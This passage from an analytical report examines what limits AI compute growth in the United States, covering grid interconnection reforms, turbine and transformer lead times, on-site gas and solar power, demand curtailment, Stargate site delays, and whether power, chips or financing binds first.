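On November 16, 2026, PJM filed a plan to study power plants and large electricity users together, which would cut the projected study time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by March 2027. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and showing who causes which costs, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load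 interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that PJM's combined process would slow down both power plants and their customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large power buyers. The combined process has a clear advantage, because a new plant next to a new data center may remove the need for upgrades that either would require alone. But it could also spread the restudy problem, because a data center that withdrew might change the results for the plants in its group. PJM's stricter entry requirements would prevent this only if they kept out enough speculative projects.

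PJM already has several faster ways to connect power plants. On June 9, 2026, FERC accepted one that lets PJM consider up to ten requests a year from large plants outside the normal process (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track*, 2026). Another rule lets a new plant take over the connection rights of a closing plant (PJM, 2026). These routes help a limited number of projects with the right size or location.

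Texas tried to study grid connection requests in batches instead of one by one. State regulators approved the first round, called Batch Zero, in June 2026. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, and ERCOT delayed the batch (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). Applicants had to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community or risk losing access to the grid. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the delay could cost projects up to $15 billion. An audit could remove many phantom requests, but serious projects have to wait for it to finish.

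Britain has gone further in abandoning first-come, first-served order. In 2025, with more than 700 GW in the queue, its grid operator began ranking projects by whether they were ready to build and whether they were needed under the government's energy plan.

These reforms mainly affect the studies. If PJM halves its study time, a project saves one year, but the utility still has to build the upgrades and the developer the plant. PJM has processed more than 170 GW of generation requests since 2023 but remains short of generation. In a survey of power developers cited by Works in Progress, transmission construction was the leading cause of delay.

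### Equipment and construction

The table compares the main lead times in the United States. Some of these steps can overlap, so the rows don't add up to a total.

| Item | Time needed | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt-scale data center | Up to 2 years | Construction |
| Solar farm with batteries | 1–2 years | Construction, once permits and a connection are in place |
| Gas power plant | 2 years or more | Construction after permits |
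| Large transformer or high-voltage breaker | About 3 years | Order to delivery from an American factory |
| Large gas turbine | About 4 years | Manufacturer's backlog at the end of 2025 |
| Connection for a new power plant | About 5 years | Application to operation |
| New transmission line | More than 10 years | Average for lines since 2005 |
| New reactor | More than 10 years | Construction of the two newest reactors at Vogtle, Georgia |

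The times for data centers, gas plants, transformers, breakers and transmission lines come from Anthropic. Its figure for transformers and breakers dates from July 2025. Of the plants in the table, solar farms with batteries are the quickest to build, but they wait far longer for permission to connect than they take to build.

A few manufacturers dominate the market for large gas turbines. GE Vernova told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 GW of orders and reservations, and would reach an output of 20 GW a year by mid-2026. At that rate, the last customer in line would wait about four years. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are all expanding production, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, as Patel reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026).

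These companies have reason to expand cautiously. American developers built around 200 GW of gas plants in the first half of the 2000s, then nearly stopped ordering. Demand for large turbines slumped again in the following decade, and in 2017 GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business. A manufacturer that adds a factory today needs orders to continue for many years after it has filled the current backlog.

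Manufacturers can't rely on the interconnection queue to predict demand for turbines. Interconnection.fyi counted 305 GW of proposed gas plants in the middle of 2026, up from 247 GW six months earlier. If gas projects succeed at the overall rate for past requests, 13 percent, about 40 GW will operate, which equals two years of GE Vernova's planned output. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reports that developers planned to open 6.3 GW of gas plants in 2026. At that pace, building everything in the queue would take about 48 years. Firm turbine orders are better evidence of demand because customers have paid deposits.

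Waiting for a study or a turbine before construction uses almost no energy, so it doesn't change the energy balance of a growing fleet. But if plants stand idle for D years after builders have spent the energy to make them, the share of output that must be reinvested rises from gT to gT × e^(gD), where g is the fleet's continuous growth rate and T is its energy payback time. For a solar fleet that doubles every year and has a payback time of one year, six months of idleness would raise the share from 69 to 98 percent. Developers have strong financial reasons to avoid this, and most don't install panels until they are confident of a connection.

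### Ordering power before anyone needs it

Long lead times force utilities and manufacturers to rely on forecasts. AI's demand for power will be 7.6 times as large in five years if it grows by 50 percent a year, but 3.7 times as large if it grows by 30 percent. A fairly small error in the growth rate could therefore lead a utility that has to order five years ahead to build twice as much as it needs, or half as much. With a two-year lead time, the same error would change the requirement by only a third.

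Building too little leaves data centers without power, but when utilities build too much, other customers or shareholders pay for the idle plants. That is why utilities now ask data center developers for more money in advance. Grid planners also have little recent practice with fast growth, because American electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023.

A takeoff would make forecasting much harder. If AI's power demand doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold during the five years that a typical plant takes to connect. If the takeoff lasted two years, such a plant could help only if its developer had applied to connect at least three years before the takeoff began.

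## How developers get power without waiting for the grid

Developers who can't wait years for a grid connection can generate power beside the data center, agree to use less power when the grid is short of supply, take over an existing connection, or split the work among distant sites. On-site gas generation is growing fastest. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts binding orders for 75 GW of on-site generating equipment for AI, but forecasts that only about 3 GW of American computing capacity will run on such power by the end of 2026.

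Developers install more generating capacity than their computers use, so those two figures aren't directly comparable. A campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 2.3 GW of generators for 1.4 GW of computing. At that ratio, 75 GW of equipment would support about 46 GW of computing, still 15 times the amount in operation.

### Why developers pay for speed

On-site power usually costs more than grid power. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compares nine on-site technologies with a grid connection and concludes that "nothing beats the wire". A combined-cycle gas plant can produce electricity for $47 per MWh, but power for a complete site that depends on one costs about $114 per MWh, including standby charges. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* (Baranko, Campbell et al., 2025) puts the cost of power from rented generators above $300 per MWh.

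Epoch AI's newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Ho, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Its main argument is that electricity costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can afford the chips can pay far more than the normal price for power.

*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Works in Progress) puts the cost of a 1.2 GW data center in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per GW. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that renting out AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year per GW. The table uses a 1 GW site as an example, spreads its cost over five years, and assumes that it runs at full load and that $80 per MWh is a normal industrial electricity price.

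| 1 GW data center | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Hardware and buildings | 6.7 |
| Electricity at $80 per MWh | 0.7 |
| Electricity at $160 per MWh | 1.4 |
| Revenue from renting out the computers | 10–12 |

Doubling the price of electricity raises the yearly cost by less than 10 percent. Five years at the higher price would cost the developer an extra $3.5 billion, but opening a year earlier would bring in about three times that amount.

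The gain is smaller than the revenue, though, because an extra year of operation also uses up a year of the hardware's life. Subtracting $6.7 billion for hardware and $1.4 billion for power from $11 billion leaves $2.9 billion, which is about enough to cover the higher electricity price for the other four years. The developer would therefore roughly break even if the price stayed doubled for five years, and come out ahead if a cheaper grid connection arrived after two. A hardware bill well above $33 billion would shrink or erase the $2.9 billion. Paying more for power makes much more sense if the chips have already arrived, because the developer has paid for them whether they run or not, and opening early would then be worth $9.6 billion.

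AI companies that sell access to their own models can earn more than their landlords. Holbrook and colleagues estimate this revenue at up to $100 billion a year per GW, with gross margins above 90 percent, compared with about $5 billion to build the power plant. At the upper estimate, gross profit would cover the cost of the plant in about 20 days. But the estimate applies only to chips that serve paying customers, and AI companies also use many chips for research and free users.

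The cost argument works better for one developer than for the whole industry. A developer who pays more can take someone else's place in line for a turbine, but the factory still delivers the same number of turbines that year. Holbrook and colleagues report that one buyer paid 46 percent more than the factory price, counting all costs, for an earlier delivery slot. High prices add to total supply only when manufacturers expand or new ones enter. Some have done so, and 22 manufacturers now have orders of several hundred megawatts each for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. Until that equipment arrives, electricity can be affordable and still be what CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity.

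### On-site gas

Developers can use gas generators as bridge power, running a data center on them until the grid connection is ready and then keeping them as backup. Elon Musk's company xAI set the precedent in Memphis in 2024, when it rented truck-mounted gas turbines and engines and brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe installed ten turbines with a combined capacity of 360 MW for the same purpose. Abilene is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, which planned to exceed 9 GW by 2029 but had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026, by Epoch AI's count.

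Developers choose among several kinds of generator. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to generate power on the ground, while an industrial turbine is a simpler machine designed for power generation from the start. Gas engines can be 14 meters long. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Pandey and colleagues gave these estimates at the end of 2025.

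| Equipment | Size of one unit | Capital cost per kW | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months to deliver, 2–4 weeks to install |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months to deliver |
| Gas engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months to deliver, up to 10 months to install the larger ones |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install |

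Turbines have since become much harder to get. According to Holbrook and colleagues, manufacturers had sold out until after 2030 by September 2026, partly because utilities want the same machines. Even the portable turbines that made Memphis so quick now take longer to get because more developers want them (Horton, 2026, *AI is going to run out of power*). Many developers have switched to engines, which few utilities buy. INNIO, maker of the widely used Jenbacher engines, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030.

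The Shackelford County campus, which will serve OpenAI, uses more than 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each. It was about to start operating in September 2026. Small engines are easy to truck in, but this many need constant maintenance. If each one needs minor servicing every 2,000 hours, the interval Pandey and colleagues use, a crew would have to service about 45 engines a week with all of them running.

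Most of the other large projects are still under contract or under construction. Microsoft signed agreements for more than 5 GW of on-site generating capacity in about the first eight months of 2026. Google is installing 930 MW of aeroderivative turbines in Armstrong County, Texas. The utility AEP agreed to use up to 1 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells as bridge power, according to Latitude Media's *The rise of on-site generation to power AI*. One such installation, for Amazon in Hilliard, Ohio, is only 73 MW.

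Small generators also burn more fuel per unit of electricity. The best combined-cycle plants convert more than 60 percent of the energy in gas into electricity, compared with about 35 percent for a simple-cycle turbine. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, fuel costs $39 per MWh for the simple-cycle turbine and $23 for the combined-cycle plant. For a 1 GW data center, the difference is about $140 million a year, little more than 1 percent of the revenue from renting out its computers. Bloom's fuel cells are about as efficient as a combined-cycle plant but cost roughly twice as much as turbines to buy.

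### Permits, pipelines and spare generators

An on-site gas plant needs an air permit, and the time this takes depends on how much pollution the plant could emit if it ran all year. Under federal rules, a simple-cycle plant that could emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant a year generally needs a full review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant emitting 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh would reach that limit at about 259 MW. Areas with serious ozone pollution have lower limits. In Dallas and Houston the limit is 25 tons, which the same equipment would reach at about 26 MW.

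Oracle ran into this problem at Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus with 1.3 GW of planned computing for OpenAI. In November 2025 the developer applied to build two gas plants there. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developer offered to limit its operation to keep emissions to 248.9 tons. State officials decided they couldn't enforce a cap so close to 250 tons. The developer lowered the cap to 245 tons, but the state agreed to hold a hearing after receiving some 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. The New Mexico Supreme Court paused the new permit proceedings in August.

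Jupiter's gas supply is also late. The pipeline company had a contract to begin service on August 15, 2026, but had no approved route by then. It now expects to begin in February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues think April or May is more likely, and they expect the full 2.45 GW to be running in mid-2028 if nothing else goes wrong. Pipelines are easier to build in Texas, where a line that stays within the state needs approval mainly from one state agency.

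xAI found a faster way through the permit process by building next to a state border. Its second Memphis data center is in Tennessee, but the power plant is a few hundred meters away in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because it classed them as temporary. In March 2026 it approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court. They have some reason to worry about air quality: Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that found nitrogen dioxide rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods after xAI installed turbines at its first Memphis site.

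Once a plant is running, it has to be reliable without help from thousands of other generators. The average American grid connection works 99.93 percent of the time, which leaves about six hours of outages a year. To match that, a plant needs spare turbines. Pandey and colleagues describe a 200 MW data center with nine 30 MW turbines, of which seven run, one is ready to start and one can be down for maintenance. That is 35 percent more capacity than the data center needs. Larger turbines are more efficient, but a single spare 400 MW turbine would add 40 percent to the capacity needed at a 1 GW site.

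AI training makes it harder to supply power without the grid because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. At xAI's first Memphis site, power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out the shafts of turbines and generators. xAI added 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load. Fuel cells also need energy storage because they can't change their output quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, devices that release stored energy almost instantly, while the largest comparable installation has 58 MW.

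### Off-grid solar with batteries

Solar panels need no gas pipeline and cause no air pollution on site. In December 2024 researchers from the payments company Stripe and the energy companies Paces and Scale Microgrids published a study of data centers that would run on their own solar farms, batteries and gas generators. pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that a system with 44 percent renewable energy would cost about the same as one that ran only on gas. A 90 percent solar system was also possible but would cost more. The researchers found enough suitable land in the American Southwest for 1,200 GW of data centers. They expected a large project to take about two years, including finding the land.

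These designs still include gas generators. Batteries can power a data center through the night, but after several cloudy days the generators may have to supply nearly the whole load. Solar therefore cuts the fuel bill much more than it cuts the number of generators a developer has to order. If a generator runs only a few days a year, the developer can buy a cheap, inefficient model.

Vernon's 2024 analysis, *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, calculates that a 100 MW data center with generators supplying 1 percent of its electricity would need 526 MW of solar panels in Yuma, Arizona, or 851 MW in San Antonio. The Yuma system would cost about $7,000 per kW of data center capacity after a federal tax credit, which is more than an on-site gas plant would cost before fuel. The government is now phasing out that credit early, which raises the cost for developers. However, a later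 paper, *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, finds that designs that keep the electricity as direct current are 17 percent cheaper. Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so these designs need less equipment to convert it to alternating current and back.

At Yuma's ratio, a 1 GW data center would need about 26 square kilometers of panel surface, plus the space between rows. Nobody has built one close to that size. The leading example is a data center in Sparks, Nevada, that Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. Even with the grid as backup, it was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, a rate that would mean 70 hours of downtime a year. A training run that saves its progress regularly can resume after such interruptions, but a company serving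 customers would probably want higher availability.

Horton thinks off-grid solar could work for a 100 MW data center but not for a 1 GW one, because a large private network needs high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Anthropic put the wait at three years in mid-2025. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* notes that small solar sites can avoid these transformers. A developer might build ten separate 100 MW solar data centers side by side and connect their computers with data cables. The campus would cost more because each data center would need its own spare capacity, but the developer wouldn't have to wait for high-voltage transformers.

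Circuit breakers in an off-grid solar system may also fail to detect a short circuit. A breaker trips when it detects the surge of current that a short circuit causes. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current during a short circuit, but solar panels and batteries supply only up to twice theirs, which may be too little to trip a breaker. Developers can fix this at additional cost by installing synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that supply the surge.

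### Cutting demand at peak times

Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of it stands idle the rest of the year. A data center that could draw less power from the grid during those few hours might connect without a new power plant. It could switch to on-site generators or batteries, send work to another data center, or slow down its chips.

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 study from Duke University's Nicholas Institute, estimated how much new demand the existing American grid could absorb if new users sometimes cut their consumption. It covered 22 grid areas that serve 95 percent of the country's load. Utility Dive reports that these areas could take 76 GW if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of the electricity they would use at full power all year, and 126 GW if they gave up 1 percent. The lower figure is about a tenth of the country's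 peak demand. An average cut would last two hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data centers could unlock 76GW of US grid capacity through optional curtailment*.

Giving up 0.25 percent of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours, or running at half power for 44. A 1 GW data center with $11 billion in annual revenue would lose about $28 million of it, or $110 million if it gave up 1 percent. Either loss is tiny compared with the revenue from connecting even a few months earlier.

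Flexibility isn't more common among developers because grid operators have to be certain that a data center will cut its load when asked, and few regions have contracts that reward it for doing so. Walsh, Farmer and colleagues (2026) recommend that states define flexible users as a separate class, with faster connections and lower charges in return for binding commitments. The rules are still contested; FERC, for example, rejected PJM's plan to cut power to large users. S&P Global (2026) expects it to take a few years for flexibility to become a standard requirement for large data centers.

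The technology is also at an early stage. In a demonstration S&P Global describes, a cluster of 256 GPUs cut its power use by 25 percent for three hours without interrupting important work. A cluster that size probably draws less than a megawatt. DCFlex, a research group whose members include Google, Meta and several utilities, is running trials at data centers around the country, according to Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare*.

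The Duke estimate treats each grid area as a whole, so an overloaded local line or substation could still delay a particular data center. Even if AI data centers got all 76 GW of spare capacity, they would use it up before reaching the 100 GW that Ostrovsky projects for the United States by the end of the decade. They would then need new firm power, as eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* also concludes.

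### Using existing plants and connections

Retired factories and power plants often leave behind substations and heavy power lines, which can save a developer years. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes how data center companies spent two decades reusing the electrical equipment of closed steel mills and car factories. Google built its first data center across from a former aluminum plant, and xAI put its Southaven turbines on a former Duke Energy site. But developers took the best sites first, and few old factories used close to a gigawatt, so companies increasingly have to build from scratch.

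A developer can also build next to a power plant that is still running, which can be quick because the plant and its grid connection already exist. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved such an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County and a 760 MW data center. But the data center takes power that other customers were using, so Texas requires it to cut its demand or switch to backup within 30 minutes when ERCOT asks. The plant can then send its full output to the grid.

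### Training across distant sites

Companies that serve AI models to users can spread their computers across many places, because requests are largely independent of each other. Training is harder to split up because the groups of chips have to share results. Each group processes different text and calculates how the model's parameters should change, then all the groups combine their changes before starting the next round.

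Fiber-optic cables can carry this traffic between cities. If a model has 5 trillion numbers and each site sends its changes at two bytes per number, each site must send 10 trillion bytes, which would take two seconds over a 40-terabit-per-second connection. Distance adds little delay, since light travels 3,000 kilometers through fiber in about 15 milliseconds. If each round of calculation lasted a minute, sending and receiving the changes would slow training by several percent. With five-second rounds, the chips would spend almost half their time waiting, unless the developer compressed the changes or let the sites combine them less often.

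Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Sevilla and Troynikov, 2025) models a 10 GW training run split across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. Each site would need about 830 MW on average, less than the computers at New Carlisle use today. The total demand would be the same, but the developer could use spare power in a dozen places instead of having to find 10 GW in one.

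Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to build sites of several gigawatts before turning to this approach. A single campus avoids the cost of long-distance fiber, and a power failure at one of a dozen sites could delay work at the other eleven. Developers may face this choice around 2030, when Ostrovsky projects that training a leading model could take 10 GW. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW.

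## Whether power, chips or money limits compute first

A data center needs power, chips and money in roughly fixed proportions, so the scarcest of them determines how much computing a company can run. Suppose a company can get enough power for 2 GW of data centers, enough chips for 3 GW and enough money for 4 GW. It will run 2 GW, and power is its binding constraint. Another gigawatt of power would let it run 3 GW, but any power beyond that would be useless without more chips.

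Idle equipment is the best evidence of what is limiting compute. Chips in storage suggest a shortage of power or buildings, and powered buildings with empty racks suggest a shortage of chips. If companies could get both chips and powered buildings but choose not to, they lack money or customers. The price of renting a working GPU is weaker evidence, because a shortage of either chips or power would raise it.

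### Forecasts for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
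| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. Latency is also a limit, because many steps of a training run have to happen in order, and each takes some minimum time however many chips the developer has.

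Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model that needed 27 MW. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that training would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

Later forecasts of AI's total power are higher. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the power industry's research institute, EPRI, extends trends in compute, chip efficiency and the length of training runs. The table compares it with the 2024 forecast and two from 2026.

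| Forecast | AI data centers in 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 30 GW in the US | 8 GW (range 2–45) |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | Over 50 GW in the US, over 100 GW worldwide | 4–16 GW |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 100 GW in the US | 10 GW |
| IEA central case, 2026 | 53 GW worldwide, averaged over the year | No estimate |

The IEA's figure measures average power use, not capacity. If data centers run at 60 percent of full power, the figure corresponds to nearly 90 GW of capacity worldwide. The forecast implies that AI's electricity use will grow about 25 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, half the rate the IEA measured in 2025.

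EPRI started from an estimate of 5 GW for American AI data centers in August 2025 and assumed that the United States had half the world's capacity. That implies 10 GW worldwide, but Epoch AI counted 30 GW of chips sold by the end of the year. Some of those chips weren't yet installed, but capacity is unlikely to have tripled in a few months, so the August estimate was probably too low. Starting from 30 GW, AI would need to grow only 27 percent a year to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030.

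It is still uncertain whether utilities and developers can deliver the power. Epoch AI cautions that the forecast of 4 to 16 GW for the largest training runs doesn't model supply constraints in detail. The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives the same range and says power is unlikely to stop scaling this decade.

### Computation per watt

Computing capacity is power multiplied by computation per watt, so their growth rates multiply too:

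growth in compute = growth in power × growth in computation per watt

If power doubles in a year and chips do 40 percent more computation per watt, compute grows 2.8-fold. If power doesn't grow, compute can still grow by 40 percent, but only if owners replace their old chips.

The 40 percent annual figure comes from nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, and EPRI gives a confidence interval of 30 to 60 percent. A broader set of 47 chips improved by 26 percent a year between 2010 and 2023. Recent chips fit either trend. NVIDIA's B200 does about 62 percent more computation per watt than the H100, released two years earlier, a gain of about 27 percent a year. Google's sixth-generation TPU is 67 percent more efficient than a model released little more than a year earlier. EPRI doesn't expect physical limits to constrain efficiency gains for at least another decade.

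Data from whole sites support the higher rate. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The ratio of the two implies that computation per watt has improved by about 40 percent a year.

OpenAI's compute has grown through both more power and more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Power roughly tripled each year, while compute roughly quadrupled. Epoch AI calculated the compute from the power, so these figures aren't an independent check on chip efficiency.

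Operations per watt may also understate progress for companies that run AI agents, because agents depend heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which have improved too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If operations per watt rose by 40 percent, the power needed to run all the chips grew by about 85 percent.

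### Stargate and other late projects

Stargate is the best test of whether developers can get power on time, because its sites are large and use several kinds of supply. The table combines completion dates as of April, from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), with later news about power.

| Site | Planned power | Projected completion | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | End of 2026 | About 1.15 GW running in November 2026 |
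| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | End of 2028 | On-site gas engines nearly ready in September 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | End of 2028 | Gas pipeline delayed until February 2027 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | End of 2028 | Local utility, with added batteries |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | End of 2028 | Grid works awaiting approval in October 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | End of 2028 | Mostly new generation and storage built by the developer |
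| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Probably the grid |

Abilene is months late. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) gives March 2026 as the original completion date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the site would reach 1 GW in July. According to Epoch AI, its computing hardware had about 824 MW by November, or 1.15 GW with cooling and other overhead. In July, Palladium expected that Abilene might not have full power until mid-2027, which now looks too pessimistic.

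The November figure could still be wrong. In April, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Abilene from 0.6 GW to 0.3 GW after a post by Oracle implied that only 0.2 GW was operational. Analysts who count buildings and cooling units in satellite images can mistake a finished building for a running one.

OpenAI also gave up a planned expansion of about 900 MW at Abilene, but this is weak evidence of a power shortage. Palladium attributes the decision to changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its cash flow and computing needs. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 MW site, so the capacity was not lost.

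The other sites provide better evidence that power is the limiting factor. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that state officials in New Mexico twice refused the route of the gas pipeline. Oracle, the main tenant, then sent the developer a notice of force majeure, which lets a company suspend its obligations because of events outside its control. According to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026), the notice would let Oracle delay payments if the site missed its 2028 target. Oracle says the project is on schedule, and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (Epoch AI, 2026) still projected completion at the end of 2028 after the pipeline was delayed.

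Oracle's AI data center in Wisconsin may miss its planned start in the second half of 2027 because regulators haven't approved the grid works it needs, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026). Skibell's *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (2026) reports that a problem involving the utility forced OpenAI to delay a $20 billion data center that would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta.

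The Milam County site is also behind its original schedule. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* describes a plan, announced in 2025, for the Milam and Lordstown sites to provide 1.5 GW within 18 months. Epoch AI's projected date for Milam is more than a year later. Ordinary construction delays could explain much of the gap.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for data centers of only 20 to 30 MW while they wait for the large sites, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). It would take about 40 of these to match Abilene. The search suggests that the companies don't have enough running computers, but it doesn't show whether power, chips or construction is causing the shortage.

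Some large projects have moved faster than analysts expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that compute growth would slow as companies took on larger projects that take longer to build. It gave the example of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which it expected to be completed in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now projects that Hyperion will have 1.6 GW of computing hardware in 2028.

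### The case for chips

Chips were probably a tighter limit than power for the world as a whole in 2026. In November Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. If power were scarcer, delivered chips should wait longer to be installed. But CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers, took only weeks to install new hardware by the end of 2025, down from about three months in May, according to Epoch AI.

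CoreWeave's short installation times could hide a power shortage, because a careful buyer would avoid taking delivery of chips before it had power for them. CoreWeave is also only one company. The price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which confirms that installed, powered computers were scarce but does not show why.

A shortage of any one component can hold up accelerator production. In 2024 Epoch AI identified high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, as the main constraints on chip supply. Adding capacity is slow. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

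Once that capacity is ready, chip supply can grow much faster than power supply. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the total computing capacity shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Abilene needs about 1.15 GW to run the equivalent of 1 million H100s. At that ratio, one quarter's TPUs would need 2.3 GW, or nearly two more sites the size of Abilene. A few quarters of such growth could make power the tighter limit again.

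### The case for money

Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, by Epoch AI's estimate. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, $1 trillion buys 20 GW, compared with 30 GW at Abilene's cost of about $33 billion per GW.

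Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle is in the weakest position. It spent $28.5 billion in a single quarter and had free cash flow of negative $5 billion, according to Wheatley.

Lenders have so far covered the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. About $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs, and another $15.2 billion pays for data centers that can hold 1.43 GW of computing hardware. Investors raised much of this while Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

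Most of those loans relied on guarantees from larger companies. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt, and the largest part of that debt pays 5.75 percent interest. Lenders charged 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't guarantee, partly because they would also be repaid last. Palladium argues that nearly all outside money for AI depends in this way on the credit of a few companies. It cites a Morgan Stanley projection that data centers will cost $2.9 trillion through 2028 and that about half of the money must come from outside the largest cloud companies.

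Both views are plausible because they concern different periods. Lenders can finance the next few gigawatts for a company like Anthropic, but continued exponential growth would soon require far more money. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require the industry to more than double its spending annually. Spending could grow that fast from $1 trillion only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

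### The risk of building too much

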